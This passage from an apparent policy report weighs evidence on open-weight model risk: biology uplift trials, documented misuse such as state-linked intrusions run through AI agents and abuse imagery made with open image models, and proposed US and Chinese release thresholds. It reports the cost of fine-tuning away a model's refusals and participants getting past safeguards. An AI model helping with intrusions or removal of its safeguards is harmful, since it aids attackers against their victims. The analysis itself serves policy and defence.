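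| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts without models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

The overall result is an odds ratio of 4.16, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. The ratio of the accuracy rates is about 3.4, which is still a large effect. The result is often misquoted. Zhang and colleagues write that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate, and a review published in September, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats the phrase.

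The comparison with experts is less impressive than it looks because experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to an hour and a half. Most of the question sets also relied on the same ten people, who alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order. This controls for differences between people but is a weaker design than random assignment. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned the other 47 participants, who worked on the longer coding problems.

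Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them. On the molecular biology test, for example, models alone scored 49%, while novices using models scored 25%. Much of the novices' gain therefore probably came from passing on the models' answers, though they didn't make full use of the models' ability.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of models in a real laboratory. The research group Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and attempt five tasks. Together, the tasks resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials.

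The organisers taught safety but no laboratory methods, so participants had to work out the procedures and choose the materials themselves. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. The model group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety filters. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

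The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, but its 95% interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is consistent with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it to more than two and a half times what it was without them.

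Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes. They assumed that 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group would finish, so 75 people per group seemed enough. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, also far too high. With the same statistical settings and a true control rate of 6.6%, detecting a doubling would have taken about 350 people per group.

Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The model group also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and on 21 of those steps, more people succeeded in the model group than in the control group.

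Hong and colleagues then combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of at least some benefit was about 85%. They chose this analysis after seeing very few successes on the main measure, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. Still, it suggests that mid-2025 models are unlikely to give novices a very large benefit in these conditions.

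Earlier public laboratory studies were much smaller or shorter. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people followed basic protocols. The pilot found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without a model. An easy task can hide uplift, as can a very hard one, because people who would succeed anyway have little to gain from help.

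### Why the results differ

The contrast is partly statistical, because Zhang and colleagues scored hundreds of answers, while the main laboratory result depended on nine people finishing. The intervals for the two kinds of task may overlap, but the estimates of 3.4 times and 1.4 times are far enough apart that the type of task probably matters too.

A novice can submit what the model writes for a computer-based task, but laboratory work also requires handling cells without contaminating them and recognising when they look unhealthy. This practical knowledge is hard to put into words, and participants in both groups of Active Site's study rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. If this explanation is right, models will keep helping novices less in the laboratory than their test scores suggest.

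However, the models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, reanalysed the trial for SecureBio and RAND in November 2026. One task starts with a purely computational choice of materials and ends with laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the model group who requested materials as having made the right choice, but many had requested several items and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 were using materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those succeeded.

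Of the 48 people who failed, 31 made a mistake that better advice could have prevented. Some of them might have failed in the lab anyway, and the 29 may have been more skilled to begin with. Even so, a lack of hands-on skill cannot be the whole explanation. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer made several of the mistakes and gave better answers to poorly written questions.

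Novices could not always tell good advice from bad or use the models effectively. Two-fifths of the model group never uploaded an image, though a photograph could have helped a model diagnose a problem. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so more use would not necessarily have helped.

The computer-based study also suggests that models help most when information is hard to find. On its Long-Form Virology task, both groups received the key research paper, and the model group did no better than the control group. Zhang and colleagues think giving people the paper removed much of the advantage of using a model. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this task is weak evidence.

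If practical skill is the main barrier, an open-weight model with better biology scores would add little to what novices can do. The marginal risk would come more from people who have laboratory skills but lack specialist knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no such pattern in cell culture, but nearly all their participants were beginners, so the study had little chance of detecting one.

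If bad advice is the main barrier, uplift will grow as models improve. An open-weight model from late 2026 could then help novices in ways that the closed models of mid-2025 did not. The reanalysis makes this at least partly likely, but it assessed newer models' advice without testing people in a laboratory. No public trial has measured how much 2026 models help novices with laboratory work.

### Relevance to open-weight models

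Almost all of this evidence comes from closed models. Hong and colleagues list only closed models and blocked access to other companies' models. Zhang and colleagues also name only closed models, one of which, Gemini 2.5 Pro, handled a third of all messages. But they also offered "a range of other models", so some answers may have come from open-weight ones. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 comparison listed no human trial for DeepSeek, Meta or Z.ai, the companies in it best known for publishing weights.

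The results still partly apply to open-weight models. Anthropic removed its model's safeguards and Active Site's models ran without safety filters, so participants got roughly the help that an equally capable downloaded model would give. But a downloaded model might lack the search tools or the ability to read images that some participants relied on.

A bigger problem is that control groups in these trials usually had only the internet, but by 2026 someone without the newest open-weight model could download an older one or ask a closed chatbot. Uplift over the internet alone could therefore greatly overstate what the next release adds. To measure that, researchers would have to give the control group the best open-weight model already available.

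They would also need to know how well closed models' safeguards work. In Zhang and colleagues' study, about 90% of the participants who had models gave no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards. If closed models give nearly as much help as open ones, publishing equally capable weights adds less risk. But developers have since tightened some safeguards. Anthropic, for example, added filters for biological weapons with Opus 4, a model that only 11% of the participants used.

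There is no comparable public trial for cyberattacks. The closest 2026 example, *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), proposes a controlled study of people repairing software flaws with and without a model. Its hypothesis is that models make people faster but their repairs less secure. Because the study concerns defence, its results would be weak evidence of how much models help attackers. One reason for the lack of trials may be that testers can let a model attack a practice network alone and see whether it succeeds. A human trial would still be useful for weaker models that need someone to guide them.

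### The delay before results come out

Developers can publish a small planning trial on the day they release a model. Independent studies have taken much longer:

| Study | A main model and its release date | Results published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, planning | Models of summer 2023 | January 2024 | About 6 months |
| OpenAI, planning | GPT-4, March 2023 | January 2024 | Over 10 months |
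| Anthropic, planning | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | May 2025 | None |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer-based | o3, April 2025 | February 2026 | About 10 months |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | February 2026 | 9 months |
| Anthropic, virology protocols | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | April 2026 | None |

Amazon tested its model before release and used the results to change it. Gupta and colleagues do not name the model, so the delay before their July 2026 paper is unclear.

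By the time the laboratory trial came out, Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic Opus 4.6 and OpenAI GPT-5.3-Codex. Open-weight models had probably caught up with the tested models by then. If they trailed by eight months, the longest of the main 2026 estimates, they would have matched Opus 4 in January 2026, a month before the results were published, though none of those estimates is specific to biology. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

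The reanalysis of why models had failed to help came another nine months later. By then, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That judgement concerned a different group from the novices in the trial, and a much stronger model than the trial tested.

### Faster designs

The laboratory trial took 57 of the 272 days between the release of Opus 4 and publication. Another 35 days passed before the first session, and the remaining 180 came after the last one, while the researchers analysed the data and prepared the paper. They could save more time by sharing early results than by shortening the trial. But officials would see figures that outsiders had not checked, and a preliminary result based on nine successes would be easy to misread.

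Researchers can also get more information from each participant. Active Site tracked 22 smaller steps, which showed a pattern that the count of full successes did not. A trial covering only the first few steps could be shorter and smaller, because more people would reach each step. But it would not show whether participants could finish the whole task, and the hardest parts may come last.

Another approach compares a new model with an older one. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

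This design could suit decisions about open weights if the best existing open-weight model replaced Opus 4.6. Everyone's program gets a running time, so even people who make little progress provide useful data. But the comparison does not measure how much either model helps compared with no model, so it could miss many small gains adding up to a large one. METR tested a harmless software task, and a speed-up there may not carry over to biology. Its pilot came out more than five months after Fable 5, though a trial set up in advance could presumably be quicker.

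A standing panel would save time on recruitment. Amazon invited over 7,000 people and registered more than 2,000 to get its 527 participants. With a panel ready, researchers could start a computer-based trial on the day a model became available. They could also reuse the control group's results, as long as the task and the internet had not changed much.

A panel of novices would be hard to reuse because its members learn. Someone who has spent eight weeks in a laboratory no longer represents a beginner, and someone who has seen a set of questions may remember the answers. Organisers would have to replace people after each trial or keep writing new tasks, which would make results harder to compare over time. A panel would also be most useful for short computer-based trials, where models have already shown large gains. A hands-on trial of 150 people would still need a laboratory, safety training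 and weeks of sessions.

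## Misuse incidents and the spread of released models

Misuse incidents are evidence of what people do with a model outside tests and trials. They are nearly always a lagging indicator for the model involved, because someone has to obtain the model, cause harm with it and then get noticed. Many cases involving open-weight models never become public, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to how common such misuse is, although a single well-documented case can still be informative.

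### How incidents become known

Developers of closed models find some misuse in their own records. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts whose Korean-language operators sought help with malware, phishing and password theft. OpenAI banned the accounts. Some of the activity matched a report by the security company Trellix on attacks against South Korean diplomatic missions, which suggests but does not prove that the same people were behind both.

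Police and security companies usually start with evidence from the victim. They can often work out how an attacker got in and what the attacker took. Identifying the model the attacker used is much harder, because phishing emails and malicious code rarely carry any trace of the model that wrote them.

Incident databases compile cases that others have published. One entry in the OECD's AI incidents monitor, *Generative AI Drives Surge in Cyberattacks in South Korea* (2026), covers a 19.5% rise in the country's cyber incidents in the first half of the year. An AI system wrote the entry from a news article, and the monitor classed it as an incident because, according to the article, attackers were using generative AI. This does not show how many of the additional attacks involved AI. Entries can also range from a single attack to six months of attacks on a whole country, so the number of entries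 is a poor measure of misuse.

All of these methods work badly for open-weight models. When a model runs on a private machine, only the user sees what it does, so the developer has no records to search. Casper and colleagues add that many parties modify and redistribute open models, often across borders, which makes it hard to establish who is accountable for a harm. Attackers have no reason to name the model they used, and even an investigator who finds a renamed copy may not be able to tell which model it came from.

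Counting reported misuse cases by model would be misleading, because a closed developer that looks hard for misuse and publishes what it finds will seem to have a more dangerous model than a developer whose weights people run in private.

### Abuse imagery made with open image models

Sexual abuse imagery of children is the clearest harm to have followed the release of open weights. Stability AI published the weights of its image model Stable Diffusion in August 2022. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove such imagery from the internet, began monitoring AI-generated material in early 2023 and published its first report on it that October, according to its *Harm without limits* (2026). Casper and colleagues write that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making this material.

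The evidence is better here than for most kinds of misuse because offenders circulate what they make, and the foundation is legally allowed to examine it. A file sometimes contains data naming the model and software used to make it, though offenders can remove this data.

The figures below come from two Internet Watch Foundation sources, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* and *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). The 2024 total for images and videos is calculated from the reported 14% increase.

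| Realistic AI-generated abuse material | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing such material | 193 | 491 | Up 154% |
| Images and videos | About 7,000 | 8,029 | Up 14% |
| Videos alone | 13 | 3,443 | About 265 times as many |

If the totals include the videos, the number of still images fell by about a third. The foundation's analysts think offenders may have moved from still images to video. The counts depend on where the analysts look and what the public reports, so they do not measure how much material exists. But a change in searching alone seems unlikely to explain the rise from 13 videos to 3,443.

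Developers released several open video models during 2025, and the Internet Watch Foundation found that offenders began using them immediately. The foundation gives the wider availability of these models as a possible cause of the increase, but it does not record which model produced each file, and some of the material comes from apps and chatbot sites whose underlying models may be closed. AI-generated material is still a small part of the abuse imagery the foundation deals with, though it tends to be more severe. In 2025, 65% of the AI videos fell into the worst legal category, compared with 43% of other criminal videos.

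Offenders also share small add-on files that change what an open image model produces. In December 2025 the foundation's analysts found 202 custom models, some of them imitating known victims, on a single dark web forum. These files can run offline on an ordinary computer, so removing one from a website does not affect copies people already have.

### Attacks using language models

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to automate intrusions against about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed the activity in September, banned the accounts and notified affected organisations. It estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work. It could make this estimate because the attackers' requests passed through its systems. If the group had run a downloaded model on its own machines, no company would have had those records or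 been able to cut off access.

For open-weight models, investigators have had to find evidence elsewhere. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LameHug, which used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder model to write commands for an infected computer. The malware sent its requests to a copy of the model hosted by Hugging Face, and its code contained the model's name. CERT-UA linked the malware to the Russian group APT28 with moderate confidence.

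A month later the security company ESET announced that it had found PromptLock, apparently the first ransomware to use a language model. PromptLock ran on gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released three weeks earlier. PromptLock turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University and not part of a real attack, so an incident count that included the announcement but missed the correction would have been too high.

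The 2026 cases are more serious. *Suspected Chinese Operators Use Claude Code and DeepSeek* (2026), a report by the security company Hunt.io, describes an attack server that left 2,431 files publicly accessible. Hundreds of them contained model output, from sessions dated June 8 to 12. Claude Code ran the commands, using DeepSeek V4 Pro for the reasoning. The operators had broken into government systems in Afghanistan and Thailand and into two companies in Taiwan, and scanned more than 5,890 government hosts across ten countries. Claude Code runs on the user's computer and can send its requests to other companies' models, so Anthropic may not have seen any of this activity.

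In late September and early October, an attacker stole personal data on at least 68,000 people from at least seven South Korean financial institutions, according to *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026). The security company CrowdStrike reported on October 7 that the attacker had used ARTEX, an open-source program in which AI agents look for weaknesses in a system and try to exploit them (*Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance*, 2026). The attacker left ARTEX settings and session histories in open folders, according to *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026). These files showed that DeepSeek V4.1-Flash was the main model and that the attacker used GLM-5.3 and the closed model Grok 4.6 in other sessions.

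The evidence about the models is much stronger than the evidence about the attacker. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that in one session, the user asked for help with a résumé and gave a birth date that implied an age of 19, then changed the age to 26. Police had by then found 28 internet addresses connected with the attacks, most of which hid the attacker's real location.

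Later that month, CrowdStrike reported a wider espionage campaign in *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). The attackers used ARTEX with a DeepSeek model and another commercial model. They targeted more than 200 organisations and gained deep access to the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). CrowdStrike recovered transcripts of the agents' work from a control server that was sometimes exposed, which is presumably how it identified the model. CrowdStrike itself attributed the campaign to a China-linked group.

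| Case | Model | How investigators identified it | From release of weights to public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| LameHug | Qwen2.5-Coder | Name in the malware's code | About 8 months |
| Government intrusions, June 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Logs on an open server | 2.5 to 3.5 months |
| South Korean banks | GLM-5.3, in a supporting role | Files in open folders | 40 days |
| Vapor Panda | A DeepSeek model | Presumably transcripts on an exposed server | – |

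In all three of the 2026 cases, the attackers had exposed their own files. More careful groups would not do this, so the known cases mostly involve careless attackers and may overstate the share of misuse that comes from low-skilled people.

Investigators also cannot tell from a model's name in a log whether the attacker downloaded the weights or paid for access to a hosted copy. Coker does not specify which happened in the case of the South Korean banks. If the attacker used DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek had records of the requests and could have closed the account, and a ban on publishing the weights would not by itself have prevented the attack. LameHug depended on a hosted copy too, but Hugging Face could host it only because Alibaba had published the weights.

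There are weaker signs of fully private use. The South Korean security company Genians found several indications that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, has used and experimented with language models on its own machines. A model that runs locally is almost certainly open-weight, unless someone stole it. But experimenting with a model is very different from using it in a successful attack.

These cases are better evidence of use than of marginal risk. The attackers in South Korea and in the Vapor Panda campaign used more than one company's models, so they might have managed without the open-weight one. To show that open weights made the difference, an investigator would need to find a task that the closed models had refused or that would have cost too much to do with them. Session histories could contain such evidence, for example a refusal followed by a switch to another model.

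### Vulnerability statistics

Researchers can use population-level figures to look for a change in total harm without identifying the model involved in each case. One candidate is the yearly count of software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers exploit to break into systems. Suppose, for illustration, that organisations record 50,000 vulnerabilities one year and 100,000 the next, and that attackers exploit 1.4% of them in both years.

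If the total number of flaws grows much larger while the share exploited stays steady, attackers exploit more flaws. In this example, they exploit 700 of the first year's flaws and 1,400 of the second year's. The steady percentage would therefore not prove that AI had no effect on attackers.

A rise in the number of exploited software flaws would not prove that AI had helped attackers. Defenders find and report many flaws so that someone can fix them, and more searching will turn up more flaws of every kind, including the few that attackers want. If many of the new finds were minor, one might expect the share of flaws that are exploited to fall, so a level share could reflect stronger attackers. The final share may also turn out higher, because flaws recorded late in the year have had little time to attract attackers. Each exploited flaw counts once, whether attackers used it against one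 company or ten thousand.

Figures like these also don't distinguish between the effects of open-weight and closed models. Some discoveries probably come from defenders using closed models, such as the partners Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview. An attacker who exploits a flaw may have used a closed model, an open-weight one, or no model at all.

Researchers could learn more from the timing of attacks. If GLM-5.3 made attacks much easier, attackers might have exploited more new flaws each week after Z.ai published its weights on August 28, and they might have exploited each flaw sooner after its disclosure. Closed models also improved that autumn, so even a clear rise in attacks would be hard to attribute to one release. A flat trend after several such releases would be somewhat more informative, because it would suggest that something other than the skill to write exploits was limiting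 attackers.

### Downloads, modified copies and cost

Measures of a model's spread can change much sooner than records of harm. People start downloading a model the day its weights come out, and modified copies can appear as soon as someone has retrained it. These measures show how quickly a capability is reaching people, but not what they intend to do with it.

The November 2026 report from the two House committees, on homeland security and on the Chinese Communist Party, gives the most detailed recent account of how hard it is to track the use of open-weight models. Its first finding is that Chinese open-weight models are already widespread in the American economy and that much of their use is hard to trace. The committees point out that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A downloader needs no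 commercial relationship with the developer, so there may be no contract or invoice to find.

Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the committees' case studies. DoorDash had made more than trivial use of 25 Chinese model families. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had built its flagship model on a Chinese model from Moonshot, and the public learned of this only after an independent developer worked it out. A criminal group's use of such models would be far harder to trace than that of these two lawful companies, which answered the committees' questions.

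According to the same summary, Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading public repository over the preceding year. Download counts are only loosely related to use, because an automated system might fetch the same model every day, while a company might download it once and run it constantly. For example, Airbnb's customer assistant runs on customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and handles about 80,000 interactions a day, which the repository's download count would not reflect.

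Counts of modified copies have a similar weakness. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) found more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on Hugging Face as of March 2026. Most presumably adapt it to a language, an industry or a smaller computer. The thousands of text models that people have modified to disable safeguards are more relevant to misuse, but a public count of these leaves out private copies and any that circulate only on closed forums, as the 202 abuse-image models did.

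The cost of removing safeguards may be more useful to a government than the number of modified copies. Bot Mutiny cites the House report, which puts the cost of cutting GLM-5.3's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3 and 6% at about $4,400. Only one group has to pay this for others to use the modified model. A tester can also measure the cost within days of release, or before release if the developer shares the weights, without waiting for misuse.

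The price of running a given capability is another early measure. According to Luong, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens in January 2026 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, although the two had the same score on a general index. A run of 100 million tokens, the budget UK AISI has used in its longest cyber tests, would therefore cost $120 instead of $481. That saving would matter little to a state agency but could matter to a criminal who needs dozens of attempts to get one success, provided the cheaper model is as good at the task. General scores are weak evidence that it is, because open-weight models have often done worse on cyber tests than on general ones.

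The committees' proposals for making the use of models easier to track include a standard for recording where a model came from and an "AI bill of materials", as Smalley reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). These would help with the committees' main concern, American companies' dependence on Chinese suppliers. They would do much less about misuse, because attackers would not document the models they use.

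### Do small incidents warn of larger ones?

Early cases of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery came too late to affect the image models behind them, but they were a leading indicator for video. In July 2024 the Internet Watch Foundation warned that advances in AI would rapidly increase the scale and realism of such material. It found 13 AI-generated abuse videos that year and 3,443 in 2025.

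That warning was relatively easy to make because the offenders already existed, wanted video, and mainly lacked better tools. Legislation was still slow. In February 2025 the UK government announced a new offence of making, possessing or supplying abuse-image generators. The bill was still before the House of Lords when the foundation published its report in March 2026, by which time the open video models had been in use for months.

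The cyber cases are less clear. After the South Korean breaches, experts warned that larger attacks could follow, as Lee reported in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026). The Vapor Panda activity that CrowdStrike observed began 17 days after the bank breaches came to light, on October 17, and had many more targets. CrowdStrike did not attribute both to the same attacker, so the first was probably not a test run for the second. More likely, ARTEX and the models that run it had become available to many groups at about the same time. An early attack of that kind is a good reason to expect more attacks with the same tools.

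These incidents are a weaker reason to expect attacks on harder targets. One of the South Korean banks lost data through a service that let loan brokers check on applications, and another through a system that supported employees' mobile work. Neither breach shows that the same models could take over a bank's core payment system. The ministry intrusions are more worrying, but how much they reveal about the models depends on how well the ministries were defended and how much of the work people did. Investigators who have the agents' transcripts are well placed to judge how much people did.

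Defenders can still learn what to fix from small incidents. After the breaches, the chairman of South Korea's Financial Services Commission admitted that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas", Lee reported. Basic weaknesses like these are worth fixing whichever model the next attacker uses.

Biological weapons may give no such series of warnings, so a government cannot count on seeing minor attacks before a major one. A novice who fails to grow a virus harms nobody and probably attracts no attention, while one who succeeds may cause a disaster at the first attempt. Police could still discover a plot before it succeeds, and the suspect's conversations with a model would then be valuable evidence.

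### Why an absence of incidents is weak evidence

Suppose each incident has a chance *q* of becoming public with the model correctly identified. If *N* incidents take place independently, the chance that none of them enters the record is

(1 − *q*)^*N*.

Nobody knows *q*, the probability that a real incident becomes known, for open-weight models. If it were 5%, there would be a 36% chance that none of 20 real incidents became known, and about a 5% chance that none of 60 did. A year without a known case would therefore be compatible with dozens of actual ones.

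Some harms, such as an attack that shut down a country's hospitals, would be noticed even if nobody knew a model was involved. An absence of such attacks is evidence that they have been rare so far, but only weak evidence against a small yearly risk. If the chance of a catastrophe were 5% a year, there would be a 77% chance of going five years without one.

A lack of recorded misuse is also evidence only about models that people have had time to use. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score at building exploits, so a lack of serious attacks with GLM-5.2 would have been little reason for confidence in GLM-5.3. Attackers need time to learn a new model and build tools around it, and investigators need time to find the attackers. A dangerous model can therefore look safe for the first few months after its release.

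A lack of reported incidents is stronger evidence when someone is searching for them and would probably find them. The Internet Watch Foundation already does this for abuse imagery. Cybercrime investigators could come closer to this by routinely checking seized or exposed servers for AI tools and recording the model's version, whether the attacker ran it locally, and which tasks it did. They would also need to publish how many servers they had checked without finding a model, so that outsiders could tell whether attackers had avoided open-weight models that year or nobody had looked.

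## Thresholds that turn a signal into a restriction

Setting a threshold in advance can shorten a government's response time, because officials have already decided how much risk is too much when the evidence arrives. The US and China have both drafted thresholds that affect open weights. The US version, which NTIA published in 2024 as an illustration, is based on who could build a weapon with a model's help. China's draft of October 2026 relies mostly on a model's size and general ability, and would give new open-weight releases an automatic licence.

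### NTIA's grid of skills and materials

At the end of its 2024 report, NTIA gives officials a template by working through the risk that models let more people in the United States, and smaller teams, build a weapon. It treats expert scientists who use AI to create more potent weapons as a separate problem.

The template has two indicators with four levels each. One is the training a person would need to make the weapon with a model's help, and the other is how hard the materials are to get. For each combination, NTIA lists the responses that an agency could consider:

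- 0: do nothing;
- 1: limit the release of weights and the use of closed models, for particular kinds of model;
- 2: make particular materials harder to get;
- 3: add security controls when customers fine-tune closed models on certain data, such as biological or chemical data.

| Source of materials | Average person | Bachelor's degree or hobbyist | Master's degree | Doctoral degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
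| Local shop or internet search | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 2 or 3 |
| Specialty supplier, no legal restrictions | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| Specialty supplier, light regulation | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | 0 |
| Specialty supplier, heavy regulation | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The web version, NTIA's *Appendix*, numbers the options from 1 to 4 but leaves the grid unchanged. This makes "do nothing" option 1, so someone who followed the grid literally would do nothing when an average person could build a weapon from heavily regulated materials. Only the PDF's numbering, from 0 to 3, fits NTIA's own example.

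In that example, someone with a specialised master's degree can use a language model to make a weapon, and a specialty supplier sells the materials without legal restrictions. The grid gives 1 or 2, so the government should consider restricting either the relevant class of models or the materials. If only people with doctorates could make the weapon using a model, the grid would give 2, and the government would consider restricting only the materials.

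If the government regulates the materials heavily, for instance by licensing both sellers and buyers, the master's-degree cell changes to 0. The government would then consider restricting models only once someone with a bachelor's degree could make the weapon. Tighter rules on materials would therefore let a government tolerate a more helpful open-weight model. These rules also remain useful after someone has published the weights, unlike a restriction on publication.

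For an average person who needs heavily regulated materials, the bottom row of NTIA's grid lists only one response, restricting models, even though the same person would presumably be more dangerous with easily available materials. NTIA doesn't explain each cell, but the likely reason is that the government has already restricted these materials and has fewer other options left.

The grid tracks danger more directly than a benchmark score, and a developer could not easily game it if outsiders did the testing. It can also give early warning if testing starts with expert red teaming of the best open and closed models, as NTIA suggests. But officials would have trouble placing a model in a column. They would need to know whether people with a given level of training could succeed with the model's help, and an uplift trial comes closer to measuring that than a capability test does.

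Even a good trial might not settle which column of the grid a model belongs in, because the grid doesn't specify a success rate. In Active Site's laboratory trial, novices with models did no better on the main measure than those without. One official could put the models in the "average person" column because four novices succeeded with them, while another could object that five succeeded without them.

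The second official has the better argument. NTIA's heading for the columns refers to people "enabled by AI", which implies a comparison with people who have no model rather than with people who already have an older open-weight model. Officials using the grid could therefore restrict a release that adds almost nothing. Option 1 also combines open weights with access to closed models, so officials would have to work out separately when open weights alone justify a restriction.

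NTIA meant the template only to show how a decision might work, and left the actual thresholds to experts on each risk. An agency could fix these problems by naming a success rate and a comparison group. The resulting threshold would be closely tied to danger, but might take most of a year to measure.

### China's draft export catalogue

China's draft thresholds are much quicker to check. On October 16, 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three of them concern AI, including large models, agents and computing clusters. Companies cannot export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

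The numbers are in an annex, which the website Token Runner goes through item by item in *Beijing's Turn* (2026). The draft would restrict a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

- the developer used at least 10^26 arithmetic operations to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

A model's training data can also bring it under the controls. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), in *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), explains that the draft would, regardless of model size, prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on its "important data". Yuyuan Tantian is a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, so its article is a good guide to the official reasoning but not an independent assessment of it.

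The draft has separate thresholds for agents. According to Rong (荣, 2026), in the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, one covers planning technology that can divide a task into at least 20 steps and complete at least 90% of the individual steps. If the steps were independent, an agent at exactly that level would finish all 20 only about 12% of the time (0.9^20). The controls could therefore apply to an agent well before it could reliably finish long tasks.

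The controls apply differently depending on how a company offers its model abroad. The table is based on a ministry spokesperson's answers, as reported in Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026).

| How a company offers a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an online service or app | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on the user's device | Outside the controls |
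| As a new open-source release | Automatic licence |
| On its own cloud servers overseas | Automatic licence available |
| As another kind of local installation overseas | Ordinary licence |

The controls would also exempt technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Of the three Chinese models Rong names with more than 2 trillion parameters, the published versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max would be exempt, but ERNIE 5.0 would not be because it is closed.

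A company would thus need an ordinary licence to install closed weights on one foreign bank's servers, but could publish the same weights worldwide with an automatic licence. This difference makes little sense as protection against misuse and more sense as a way to prevent quiet sales of Chinese technology to foreign buyers. Rong connects the revision to Manus, a Chinese-developed agent. Its company moved to Singapore and then agreed to a takeover by Meta, but Beijing blocked the deal in April 2026.

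The ministry also gives safety reasons. Its spokesperson told CCTV News that the controls would guard against AI technology spreading improperly or getting out of control. But the spokesperson also wanted to encourage open-source development, and said the automatic licence would let companies export almost as soon as they report. Crossing one of the three thresholds would therefore create a record of an open-weight release but barely delay it. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) includes both the automatic licence and the limit of 2 trillion parameters in its summary of the draft.

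### Registration and its first users

From the day of the announcement until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register with the Ministry of Commerce before they export any of the listed technologies. This covers selling a technology, licensing it for use abroad and passing control of it to a foreign owner, including deals already under way. Companies have to report who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price. A developer publishing weights could not meaningfully answer several of these questions.

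DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies known to register. Yuyuan Tantian said on October 22 that both had registered for open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), so they had finished within six days of the announcement. MiniMax confirmed to the Hong Kong stock exchange on October 23 that it had registered, but only for some of its models.

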